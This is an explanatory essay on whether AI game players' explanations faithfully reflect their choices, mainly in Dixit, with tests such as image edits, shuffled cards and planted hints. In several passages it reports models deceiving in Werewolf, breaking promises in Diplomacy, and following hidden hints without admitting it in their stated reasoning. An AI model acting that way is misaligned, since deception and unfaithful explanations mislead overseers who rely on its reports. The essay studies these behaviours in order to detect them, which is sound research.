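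It is less clear that they were good storytellers, because the random player made that role easier. Without the random player, GPT-4o would score nothing for a clue so literal that the other four models all found its card. But the random player has only a one in five chance of finding the card, so four times out of five the clue earns 3 points for GPT-4o and for each model that found the card. GPT-4o's average of 29 points is therefore good evidence that it could match clues to cards, but much weaker evidence that it could judge how hard a clue was.

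### Grading the reasons

Balepur and colleagues then examined how the models voted. A doctoral student judged whether each card a model voted for plausibly matched the clue. A card could count as plausible even if it wasn't the storyteller's. The student found more than 80% of GPT-4o's votes plausible, compared with about 70% for most of the other models.

They also sorted the models' reasons into four types. The examples here are invented reasons for voting for the rabbit card after the clue "Monty Hall".

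| Type | What is wrong with the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Nothing | "There are three closed doors, like the puzzle." |
| Implausible | It is far-fetched | "Rabbits are quick, and so are game shows." |
| Hallucination | It mentions something that isn't on the card | "A goat is standing next to a door." |
| No reasoning | It only repeats the clue, for example | "This card goes well with Monty Hall." |

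The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude, were better than the three open ones at giving convincing reasons. Most of the bad reasons were hallucinations or contained no reasoning.

A panel that used these categories would reject the empty reasons that the people at the copier accepted. It would also reject many reasons from models that were clearly not choosing at random. Molmo, for example, easily beat the random player, whatever the quality of its explanations. A bad reason is therefore weak evidence of a random choice, at least for models of this kind.

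These categories also can't show whether a reason is faithful, because a grader applies them without knowing how the model chose its card. If a model mistook the rabbit for a goat and voted for the card because of the goat, its reason would be a hallucination but still faithful. A model that always voted for the first card in the row could give a convincing reason whenever that card happened to fit, but the reason would be unfaithful.

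A milder version of this probably happens. In one part of *DIXITWORLD*, models answered 252 questions, each with a clue and six cards, and had to write a brief analysis before answering. A model with no preference for any position would pick each one about 42 times. Gemma 3 12B picked the first card 72 times, and GPT-4o picked the last one 61 times. The researchers had shuffled the cards, so the right answers are very unlikely to have been spread that unevenly.

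*DIXITWORLD* reports no grades for these analyses, but it includes an example from a full game. The clue was "Silent echoes in the hollow hall". The voter rejected a puppet on a dark stage and a man on a floating staircase because neither picture had a hall, and chose a bare room with a mounted deer's head. The vote was right, and the explanation is good because it covers why the other cards were worse. A model biased toward the first card could still write a comparison like this every time without mentioning position, just as none of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned where the stockings lay. But position can't have decided most of Gemma's answers, because Gemma picked the first card only about 30 more times than expected.

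### Three games against people

Balepur and colleagues also played three games themselves against GPT-4o Mini, a smaller and cheaper model. It averaged 22 points, while the three people averaged 30.3, 25.7 and 20.3. They conclude that the model beat one of them. However, its lead over that person came entirely from the last game, in which the person scored only 14. In the other two games, the person finished one point ahead.

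The people knew they were playing against a model, which Kunda and Rabkina wanted to avoid. They might have guessed anyway from the length of the model's clues, which averaged 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), while human clues averaged fewer than four. A four-word limit on clues would have removed this difference.

In one round, the model's clue was "A chef of creativity, mixing flavors from the past". Its reason was that the quirky character on the card looked ready to "serve memories from a can". One person found the card, and the other two voted for a decoy. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can write ambiguous clues, but one round is very little evidence. A clue with no information would also split three voters who were guessing about two times out of three. The model's reason explains how the clue fits the card, but it can't explain why two people chose the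 decoy, because the model wrote the clue before anybody had played a decoy.

### Clues that contain their own explanation

Most of the models' clues were less cryptic than that. Balepur and colleagues noticed that models tended to describe the picture, with clues such as "Child reaching for the moon", while people preferred references such as "Rapunzel". The researchers may have partly caused this by instructing the storyteller to think of a phrase "that describes this image".

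Kommers and colleagues studied this difference on a larger scale in September 2026. They took 350 five-player rounds from Boiteajeux and had six open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) write clues for the cards that people had played. Each model did this with two prompts, which produced 4,200 clues in total. One prompt contained little more than the rules. The other told the model to consider how the other players would understand the clue, use metaphors and allusions, and aim for two correct votes out of four.

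These models gave no reasons. Kommers and colleagues told them to reply with only the clue, and switched off the reasoning mode in models that had one. The models saw one card, which a person had chosen, so they had no choice of card to explain either.

Kommers and colleagues think that lucky guesses on empty clues are probably not a major problem when people play Dixit. When models played, however, such guesses meant that the researchers could not tell from the game's score when a model had failed at the task. They therefore had raters compare each clue with all five cards and judge whether it was too vague to point to any card, so specific that it fitted only one, or somewhere in between. The raters did not know which card was correct or who had written the clue. Five of the researchers rated 150 clues. Two AI models rated the full set after their ratings of those 150 had matched the panel's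 about as well as a single panel member's did.

These are some of the clues for two of the cards. The literal ones give a fair idea of what the cards look like.

| Storyteller | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | "Let it go" | "Christina Rossetti" |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, rules only | "A woman in a long blue cloak" | "A white figure in a stormy field" |
| Qwen3.5-35B, rules only | "Girl in green coat in snow" | "Snowman built by a child" |
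| Kimi-VL, rules only | "A woman with a head injury" | "I left my shirt in your car" |
| Gemma 3 27B, rules only | "Lost in wintry contemplation" | "Ephemeral, fleeting, almost gone" |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, coached | "The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse" | "The ghost of a forgotten dream" |

When the models were given only the rules, the share of their clues that were too specific ranged from 28% for Gemma to 93% for GLM, compared with 2% for people. Coaching helped every model, and Gemma's coached clues were as well balanced as people's.

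Coaching did not increase the models' use of cultural references. The raters found that 43% of human clues required some cultural knowledge, such as knowing the song from *Frozen*, compared with 3.9% of the models' clues. The prompts' limit of three to six words is probably not the main reason, because it would rule out "Rapunzel" but allow "Let it go", and the coaching suggested allusions.

Like other direct clues, these literal clues are easy to justify, but the reason adds little. A grader would find "The card shows a girl in a green coat in the snow" convincing, unless the grader, like GLM, thought the coat was blue. The reason would probably also be faithful.

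A literal clue needs no explanation to show that it was not random. With the rules-only prompt, the AI raters could pick out the right card from the model's clue on 83% to 100% of the boards, compared with 34% for human clues. A program that drew its clues from a list could not match them to the cards this well. Literal clues meet Kunda and Rabkina's requirement that choices not be completely random, but they still fail at the game. An organiser would want to know why the storyteller expected anybody to miss the card, and a storyteller who just describes the picture may never have considered this.

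Explanations would be more useful for Kimi's clues. "A woman with a head injury" might be a misreading of the picture, and "I left my shirt in your car" might be a joke about the white figure or be unrelated to it. The raters judged both clues to be well balanced. A short reason from the model might show how it arrived at each clue, or at least give a referee something to check against the card.

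### Checking a reference

One of Kommers and colleagues' raters searched for the sources behind the clues, but some cases remained unclear. A search can establish that a source exists, but not that the storyteller had it in mind. For example, searching for "Cold winds of change are coming", one of Qwen's coached clues for the first card, would soon turn up a speech by Harold Macmillan and a song by the Scorpions, but the clue may refer to neither. The clue "Christina Rossetti" has an obvious source, but its connection to the card is unclear because she wrote poems about snow and about the wind, and the clue could refer to either. Only one of the four voters found that card. The storyteller's own explanation would add information about the intended connection that no search could provide.

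### A shared set of stories

Kommers and colleagues thought that bigger models could probably do the task as they had designed it. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested larger models, including three from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), in a game with Dixit's rules and 156 AI-generated cards. They told every model to think step by step before each decision.

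The models still gave clues that were too easy. In 100 four-player games, all the voters found the card in 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rounds as storyteller and in about 75% of GPT-5's and Claude's. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, did slightly better than Gemini, at 52%. Newer models may do better, and the study had no human players for comparison.

Some of the easy clues were quite witty. For a card with a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". A panel would surely accept an explanation of the pun, but the clue scored nothing because everybody understood it.

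Ahuja and colleagues then gave some of the models ten little-known short stories to read before playing. A player who had read the stories could refer to one in a clue that only another player who had read them would recognise. For example, Gemini played a card with a turkey on it and referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only the other player who knew the stories found the card. An inability to use references is therefore unlikely to explain why models without such stories fail to make cultural references.

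In one version, Gemini and GPT-5 both had the stories, and Ahuja and colleagues told them so. In another, each model knew only that it had the stories and that other players might not know them. It could have worked out from the other model's clues that they both had the stories, since it remembered the last three rounds. The researchers counted how many clues referred to a story, and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they realised another player knew the stories.

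| Model | Told that another player knew the stories? | Clues that referred to a story | Signs of realising that another player knew them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% |

Gemini kept referring to the stories although nobody had told it that this would help, and its average score as storyteller rose slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.0. But its thinking almost never contained the fact that made these clues work. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced its clues without the model explicitly realising why they were useful. This is a little like what happened with the students who had memorised "ocean-moon" and then thought of Tide.

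The comparison with the students is limited, because they didn't mention the word pairs at all, while Gemini could name the story behind a clue when the researchers asked. "It comes from the Thanksgiving story" might be a faithful account of where the clue came from. But it seems to give no good reason to expect that one voter would recognise the story and another wouldn't. Human players' explanations often leave out such a reason too.

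It is also possible that Gemini worked out who knew the stories without writing it down. Ahuja and colleagues warn that the thinking text may not faithfully represent what the model computes, and that they could see only a summary of GPT-5's. But GPT-5's behaviour fits its text better. When nobody told it about the other player, it rarely used the stories, and its score as storyteller fell from 4.8 to 1.2.

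### Expert vocabulary and secret roles

AI players have given far more reasons in other games than in Dixit. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition platform on which ten leading models of February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player poker. The models had to explain every action using concepts such as pot odds (the cost of staying in a hand compared with the money to be won), but the ranking was based only on chips, not on the explanations.

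Telling a player to use expert concepts will make its reasons sound expert, whatever led to its bets, but it also makes some of those reasons easier to check. For example, a player who must pay 10 chips for a chance at a pot of 30 needs to win more than a quarter of the time to make a profit. The platform reveals both players' cards after each hand, so a referee can catch a player who gets the odds wrong. If the odds are right, the referee still doesn't know whether the player worked them out before deciding to call.

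A good poker player should also act at random in some situations. A player who always bluffs with the same hands becomes predictable, so the best strategy may be to bluff with a certain hand one time in three. A faithful explanation of such a bluff would be that this was one of those times. A panel looking for a reason in the cards might well reject that explanation, even though the player had thought carefully about how often to bluff.

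In Werewolf, players often have to give false reasons. Most of the group are villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate, while a few secret werewolves try to avoid suspicion. *WOLF* (2025) describes a version in which AI players keep notes that only the researchers can read. In its example, a werewolf notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, and tells the other players that Raj's hesitation is suspicious.

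The public statement might persuade the villagers, but it can't be the werewolf's real reason for accusing Raj, because a werewolf knows who its partners are. An observer who knows the werewolf's secret role can work this out without the private notes. The notes may show what the werewolf was planning, if they are faithful, but the model wrote them too, so they need checking like any other explanation. A Dixit player has no secret role that would expose a false reason.

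### Statements that later moves can test

Diplomacy is a strategy game in which players negotiate before writing their orders. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), one judge picked out the promises that a model made while playing France, and another checked them against its next orders. The models most often broke promises to support another player or to join an attack. The sample was only eight games per model, and a broken promise may be a lie, a change of plan or a badly written order. Still, checking promises against orders is a much stronger test than asking whether they sound sincere, because the player commits itself before it moves.

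The word game Codenames can require a similar commitment. In *Playpen* (2025), an AI clue-giver must list its target words when it gives the clue, and it can't change the list afterwards. Its partner doesn't see the list, but a referee can compare it with the partner's guesses. As in the human games, though, the clue-giver may have chosen the clue before the targets.

With some older programs, there is no doubt about how they chose a clue. Spendlove and Ventura, in *Competitive Language Games as Creative Tasks with Well-Defined Goals*, built Codenames players that represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears. Words from similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The program does the following:

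1. It lists every group of two to four of its own team's words.
2. For each group, it adds up the vectors of those words and subtracts the vectors of all the words its partner should avoid.
3. It scores every possible clue by how closely the clue's vector points in the resulting direction, and makes a shortlist of the best ones.
4. It picks the group whose shortlist has the highest average score, and gives the best clue on that list.

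If "ambulance" is a target and "doctor" is a word to avoid, this should favour "siren" over "emergency". A person who gave "siren" as a clue would probably say that ambulances have sirens. A faithful explanation of the program's choice would describe directions and averages, and would have to include "doctor". Most listeners would find "ambulances have sirens" more plausible, and it is true, but no step in the program uses the fact in that form.

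Dixit explanations most often leave out why the storyteller expected only some voters to find the card, and none of these statements covers that. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes a text-only game similar to Dixit that comes closer. The storyteller and a partner see six short descriptions of surreal scenes, such as a clock melting over a park bench. The storyteller must point to one using two to four words from a list, and predict how confident the partner will be, from 0 to 100%. The storyteller's score depends on how accurate this prediction is. A storyteller could therefore play safe by giving an obvious clue and predicting 100%, whereas an obvious clue would score nothing in ordinary Dixit.

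An organiser could borrow the idea by having every storyteller write down, before the vote, how many players will find the card. Over many rounds, these predictions would have to be more accurate than always guessing the average. This would test whether a player can judge its audience, which neither the score nor a remark about three doors can do on its own. It would still not expose the random chooser with a fluent explainer, because the explainer could make the predictions too.

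## Checking an explanation against the player's behaviour

Kommers and colleagues give the example of a Boiteajeux round in which the storyteller's card shows a woman in a long cloak in the snow, and the clue is "Let it go". Three of the four voters found the card. Four people guessing blindly would do that well about 5% of the time, so the clue probably pointed to the card. The link is *Frozen*, a Disney film in which Elsa, a queen with magical power over ice, sings "Let It Go" on a snowy mountain.

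A person gave this clue, but suppose a machine had given it and explained, "I meant the song from *Frozen*. The snow and the cloak reminded me of Elsa." That explanation may be accurate. Or the machine may say "Let it go" for all sorts of cards, because the phrase is vague and often divides the players' guesses. In that case, the card happened to show snow, and the machine made the connection to *Frozen* only when asked for a reason.

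The votes and the explanation could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an organiser can rerun the machine. This takes a saved copy of the machine and of everything it received before its turn, but no access to its internal workings. Here are seven tests the organiser could try:

| Test | Result that would support the reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal a reason before the vote | The sealed note already names the song | The song comes up only after the voters mention it |
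| Check the cited facts | The card has snow and a cloak, and the song is from *Frozen* | The reason cites a snowman that isn't on the card |
| Edit out the snow and the cloak | The machine almost stops referring to the film | "Let it go" comes up as often as before |
| Shuffle the hand | The machine keeps choosing the same card | It keeps choosing the same position |
| Ask for a defence of another card | Readers can tell the real defence from the forced one | Readers can't tell them apart |
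| Predict new clues from the reason | The reason makes the predictions better | The predictions are no better, or worse |
| Ask follow-up questions | The machine names a small change that does stop the clue | The change it names makes no difference |

### The sealed note and the cited facts

If the machine's sealed note reads "a woman leaving her past behind", and it mentions *Frozen* only after three voters have, the later explanation is probably a rationalisation. A sealed note about Elsa is weaker evidence, because the machine could have chosen the clue out of habit and written the note just afterwards.

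Having the machine write its reason before the clue doesn't fully solve this, because the reason can still be a rationalisation of a choice the machine was already leaning towards. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tracked how confident 18 vision-language models were in their answers over the course of a chain of thought. The models tended to reinforce whatever answer they had leaned towards early on.

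The organiser can check the facts in an explanation by using a search engine and looking at the card. If the machine mentions a snowman that isn't there, it may have made the snowman up to justify the clue, or it may have misread the picture. The organiser can find out which by asking fresh copies of the machine to describe the card. If they also report a snowman, the machine probably misread the picture, and its reason may still be faithful.

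Correct facts in an explanation are weak evidence of reasoning, because a machine choosing out of habit would cite the same facts. They are still worth checking separately from the choice. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, in *Journey Before Destination*, point out that a model can reach the right answer through false statements about an image, or describe the image correctly and then get the answer wrong.

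### Painting out the snow

For the edit test, the organiser replaces the snow with sand and the cloak with a raincoat, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and gives the new card to a copy of the machine that has never seen the original card. If the snow and the cloak led to the original clue, the copy's clue should not refer to the film.

One run on each card is not enough, because language models pick their words partly at random. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the machine gives the clue "Let it go" in 30% of runs on the original card. Even if the edit made no difference, a single run on the edited card would probably produce a different clue, and five runs in a row would all produce other clues 17% of the time.

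The organiser also needs a control edit, a change of about the same size to something the explanation did not cite, such as a patch of sky. This is because editing software can also blur a face or shift the colours, and the machine may react to those changes instead of the missing snow. If the control edit makes the clue less frequent by as much as removing the snow does, the test gives no evidence that the snow mattered. Making the machine always pick its most likely word would remove the variation between runs, but a trivial edit could still change the clue when two clues are almost equally likely.

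With 100 runs on each card, the results might look like this. The numbers are made up.

| Card | "Let it go" from a machine reminded of the film | "Let it go" from a machine with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 |
| Patch of sky altered (control edit) | 28 | 31 |
| Snow and cloak replaced | 2 | 29 |
| The rabbit and the three doors | 0 | 30 |

A machine that gives an accurate explanation can still fail this test if the organiser removes too little. If the organiser removes only the snow, the cloak might be enough to suggest Elsa, so the organiser should remove the cited details together as well as one at a time.

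A machine can also pass the edit test without having thought of the film when it chose the clue. It may have learned that "let it go" often appears next to pictures of snow, and only later made the connection to the film. The test shows which parts of the card affected the clue, but not how the machine interpreted them.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates the edit test for questions about photographs. A vision-language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second AI model picks out the detail that, according to the explanation, decided the answer. An image editor changes it, and the first model answers and explains again. The first model gets a point only if an AI judge finds that the new answer fits the change and that the new explanation reflects it.

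Across 120 examples, the average scores of five models ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores depend a good deal on which model picks the details and judges the results. When Ding and colleagues used a different model for both, Gemini's score fell to 0.56, eliminating its lead over the next-best model. They also didn't compare these edits with edits to details the explanations left out, so the scores can't show whether the cited details mattered more than others.

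An example in their instructions shows why a low score can be unfair. A model labels a man a doctor and gives his white coat and stethoscope as the reason. The editor then replaces the stethoscope with headphones. The man still has the white coat, so the model's reason is not necessarily false if its answer is still "doctor".

### Which details matter, and which get a mention

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out the detail that mattered most. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs and cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs, and still never mentioned gender.

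Their general method changes every important detail in a question, not only the ones the explanation cites. For each detail *C*, they calculate two numbers:

- The effect of *C* is the average of D(answers after changing *C* ‖ answers to the original question) over the possible changes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the change makes no difference.
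- The mention rate of *C* is the share of explanations that imply that *C* affected the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between each detail's effect and how often the model mentions it, so a model scores well if it often cites the details that matter and seldom cites the others. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question and used a statistical model to pool information across similar details.

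On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error were so wide that the ranking could be due to chance. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited the patient's vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

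An organiser could do the same with the *Frozen* card by changing the snow, the cloak, the woman and the sky one at a time. If the woman's pale hair mattered more than the snow, the machine's explanation would be incomplete but partly right. If only the sky mattered, the explanation would be hard to defend.

### Another order and another card

To test the machine's choice of card separately from its clue, the organiser deals the same six cards in a new order and runs the machine again. Six deals are enough to put each card in each position once, and the organiser should repeat each deal several times. A machine that always takes the first card will take a different card in each of the six deals, so the snow can't explain its choice of card, although it might still explain the clue.

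Shuffling the cards rules out only position as the cause of a choice. A machine could still pass by always choosing the card with the most white in it and then mentioning Elsa in its explanation. A machine that generates the phrase "Let it go" first and then looks for a card that fits would also pass, and its stated reason for choosing the card could be completely faithful.

The organiser can also have the machine defend a card it didn't choose, as people did in the experiments with swapped photographs. The organiser gives a copy of the machine the card on which somebody chisels a cloud into a pigeon, and tells it that it played this card with the clue "Let it go". It might answer that the sculptor is about to let the pigeon go. People then compare this defence with the real one, about *Frozen*, without knowing which is real.

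If these readers can't tell the two apart, a convincing explanation from this machine is no evidence of how it chose. The explanation about *Frozen* may still be true, because a machine can be good both at giving its real reasons and at inventing reasons. If the readers can tell, it may only be because the song fits the snow better than it fits the pigeon. A fairer comparison would use a card that fits the clue almost as well, such as the decoy that misled the fourth voter.

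In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had language models justify both the answers they had given and answers they had rejected. People then used the explanations to predict how the models would answer related yes-or-no questions. They were right 83.4% of the time with explanations of the given answers and 38.2% with explanations of the rejected ones. The comparison was easy because the models had answered the original questions correctly, so the explanations of rejected answers argued for wrong ones. Dixit clues have no right or wrong answer, so false explanations of them would be harder to detect. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn more from an explanation by using it to make predictions than by judging how it sounds.

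### Predicting the next clue

Suppose the organiser has one card showing a child releasing a balloon and another showing an empty ice palace. Someone who knows only that the machine once said "Let it go" might expect it to use that clue for the balloon. Someone who has also read its explanation would expect a reference to *Frozen* for the palace. The organiser then gives both cards to the machine many times and counts how often each person was right.

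Chen and colleagues use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's answers to other questions. In one example, GPT-4's explanation for why it might be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca was that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but its answer was the opposite.

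Predictions from the explanations were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations that a model wrote before its answer did about as well as those it wrote afterwards. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers, which is the most important result for an explanation requirement.

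An 80% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with no explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two details. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is the best recent evidence that AI models' explanations contain information about how the models behave.

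However, another model's explanations helped nearly as much. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. A model's own explanations seem to contain a little information about its choices that another model's explanations lack, but a model that is good at explaining another player's choices could still do quite well on this test. An organiser should therefore include another model's explanation of "Let it go" as a control.

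Random variation also limits these scores, because nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers vary between runs. The researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of the most likely answers would give a gain of 78% for one model and 91% for another. Both had actual gains of about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the explanations that misled every predictor. In a moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though its clear and reasonable-sounding principle implied that it would go straight again.

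*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations can help people as well as AI models make these predictions, but that how much they help depends on how the researchers write the new questions. An organiser who picks only snowy and sunny cards will mostly test whether the machine notices snow. The balloon is a better test, because the film and the ordinary meaning of the words lead to different predictions.

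### Asking what would have changed the clue

A follow-up question can make the machine predict its own behaviour. The organiser asks for the smallest change to the card that would have stopped the machine from saying "Let it go". If it suggests turning the snow into grass, the organiser makes that edit and runs the machine again.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to text. It checks whether the edit a model proposes changes the model's answer, how small the edit is, and whether it involves the evidence people marked as relevant. The size matters because a machine could pass the first check by suggesting a completely different picture, which would change almost any clue.

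Other questions can test the part of the reason that players usually leave out. For example, the machine might say it expected somebody to miss the card because not everyone knows *Frozen*. The organiser can then rerun the round with an extra message saying that all four voters love Disney films. If the machine had considered its audience, it should now prefer a different clue. If it says "Let it go" as often as before, it probably came up with this reason after choosing the clue. This test is not perfect either, because the extra message may prompt the machine to think about its audience for the first time.

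Questions such as "Who sings it?" test only the machine's knowledge of the film. Each question should also go to a separate copy of the machine, because a copy that has access to its earlier answers can make the new answer agree with them even if it has no more information about how it chose.

### Planting an influence

Before the machine's turn, another player might complain about a lost point and hear the reply "Let it go". The phrase could easily influence the clue, as "ocean-moon" influenced the students who then thought of Tide. The organiser can include the remark in only some runs. If the clue comes up in 60% of runs with the remark and 30% without, the remark accounts for about half of the clues in the first group. If the machine's explanation still includes only Elsa, it is missing an important influence.

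Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. In some versions, they added a suggested answer to the question or gave the model worked examples in which the answer was always (A). In another, they asked the model to choose between two people in a question that invited stereotypes, and added weak evidence about what each person was doing. Matton and colleagues explain that the model could use this evidence to justify a biased choice. Turpin's team found that models often followed the planted influence without mentioning it in their explanations.

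In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models also often used hints without mentioning them. The team still considered chains of thought useful for detecting unwanted behaviour, but not enough on their own.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that the problem persists. Telling models in plain words that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was right made them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet when the models had to explain their answers, three of the four credited the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4%.

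Hints in a picture seem even harder for models to report. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that vision-language models mentioned subtle hints in images less often than explicit hints in text. For *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) chose 50 questions about the colours of shapes that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could answer correctly without hints. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times, but there were only 6 cases in which it didn't mention either hint.

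The explanations thus disclosed more while the answers got worse. Most of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint, so a judge who gave credit for mentioning any hint would have missed that they left out the marks. The equivalent in Dixit would be a machine whose explanation mentions hearing "Let it go" at the table but not its preference for cards with white borders.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested newer commercial models. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the hints in 20 of 42 questions about shapes and mentioned them every time. These samples are small, but they count against the view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests are losing their value because better models seldom follow hints.

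Training models on explanations may help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that untrained models almost never admitted to following a hint when asked why they had given an answer. After this training, a model with 397 billion parameters improved to the level of Claude Opus, which had read the same conversation as an outside observer, but a much smaller model did not improve. Matching an observer is useful progress, but Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard requires the model to do better than the observer.

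A machine can also easily earn credit by mentioning a hint every time. In one part of that study, Opus gave the hint as a reason for its answer in nearly every case, including all those where the hint had not caused the answer. An organiser who plants a remark in some runs should therefore check that the machine doesn't also give remarks that had no effect as reasons.

### Is a missing reason a false one?

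Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an incomplete explanation can still be faithful. No short text can include everything that happens inside a large model. For example, "The snow reminded me of Elsa" may be true even if the machine had also received the phrase as input five minutes earlier.

Researchers repeated the hint tests with three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it. The researchers then generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or was hidden in the formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

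This suggests that some models can report some hints but usually leave them out. It is less reassuring for a referee, who normally reads one explanation, because a model that mentions the hint one time in eight has an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is stronger. They replaced some of the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint with three dots, and in many of their settings this changed more than 20% of the answers. The text had therefore helped produce those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

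An organiser who can edit the machine's chain of thought could try something similar, changing "snow, a cloak, Elsa" to "snow, a cloak, a lost traveller" and seeing which clue the machine gives. But a changed clue would not prove that the machine had reasoned from the snow to the song, because it may only have copied the last item.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues provide a good warning about this. They gave Qwen 50 questions about recoloured objects, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen got 3 right with the reasoning it had written under the influence of the hints, and 30 with reasoning it had written when there were no hints. It got 38 right when given only the answer from the hint-free run, and 1 when given the reasoning from that run without the answer. The hint-free reasoning seems to have helped mainly because it contained the answer.

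### Faithfulness or consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests change a model's input and compare its outputs, so they can show only whether its answers and explanations agree. A model could produce its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still agree every time. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got widely different results, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing.

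They also make the fair criticism that a model may be unable to recognise that a planted hint influenced it, and so can't be expected to report it. Its explanation would still be a poor guide to its choice, but the omission would not be a sign of dishonesty.

The main argument is right about how a choice comes about, but it understates what the edit test can show. If replacing the snow makes the clue disappear and a control edit doesn't, the snow affected the clue, whatever explanation the machine gives. The edit can't show whether the machine went from the snow to Elsa and then to the song, or straight from the snow to the phrase, but evidence from its internal activity might.

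An organiser may not need to settle that. The edit test rules out random choices much better than an explanation alone does. The prediction test is more useful against the Eliza effect, because a lucky phrase wouldn't explain why a machine refers to *Frozen* for an ice palace but not for a balloon.

### Whether explanations help a partner

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps the people who play with the machine. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this with an image-guessing game in *Can You Explain That?*. A program secretly picked one of five similar images, and a person tried to find it by asking questions. The program often answered wrongly, so the person had to work out which answers to trust.

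Some players also saw explanations. One kind highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the program's answer. Another gave the program's answers to five related questions. In 1,469 games with 69 people, players won 69% of games with explanations and 62% without. The related answers helped most, while the highlighted areas on their own made no clear difference.

In one game, the program answered that its image contained a toilet. The obvious choice was the fourth picture, but the related answers showed that the program also detected a toilet in the fifth, where it had probably mistaken a sink or a bathtub for one. The player asked about a sink and found the right image. The most useful explanations in this study were therefore further examples of answers the program would give, rather than reasons for its answers, and these examples let the player discover its mistakes.

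Explanations that independent raters judged wrong made players less likely to win than if they had seen no explanation. But when most of the program's answers were wrong, even a few correct explanations helped considerably.

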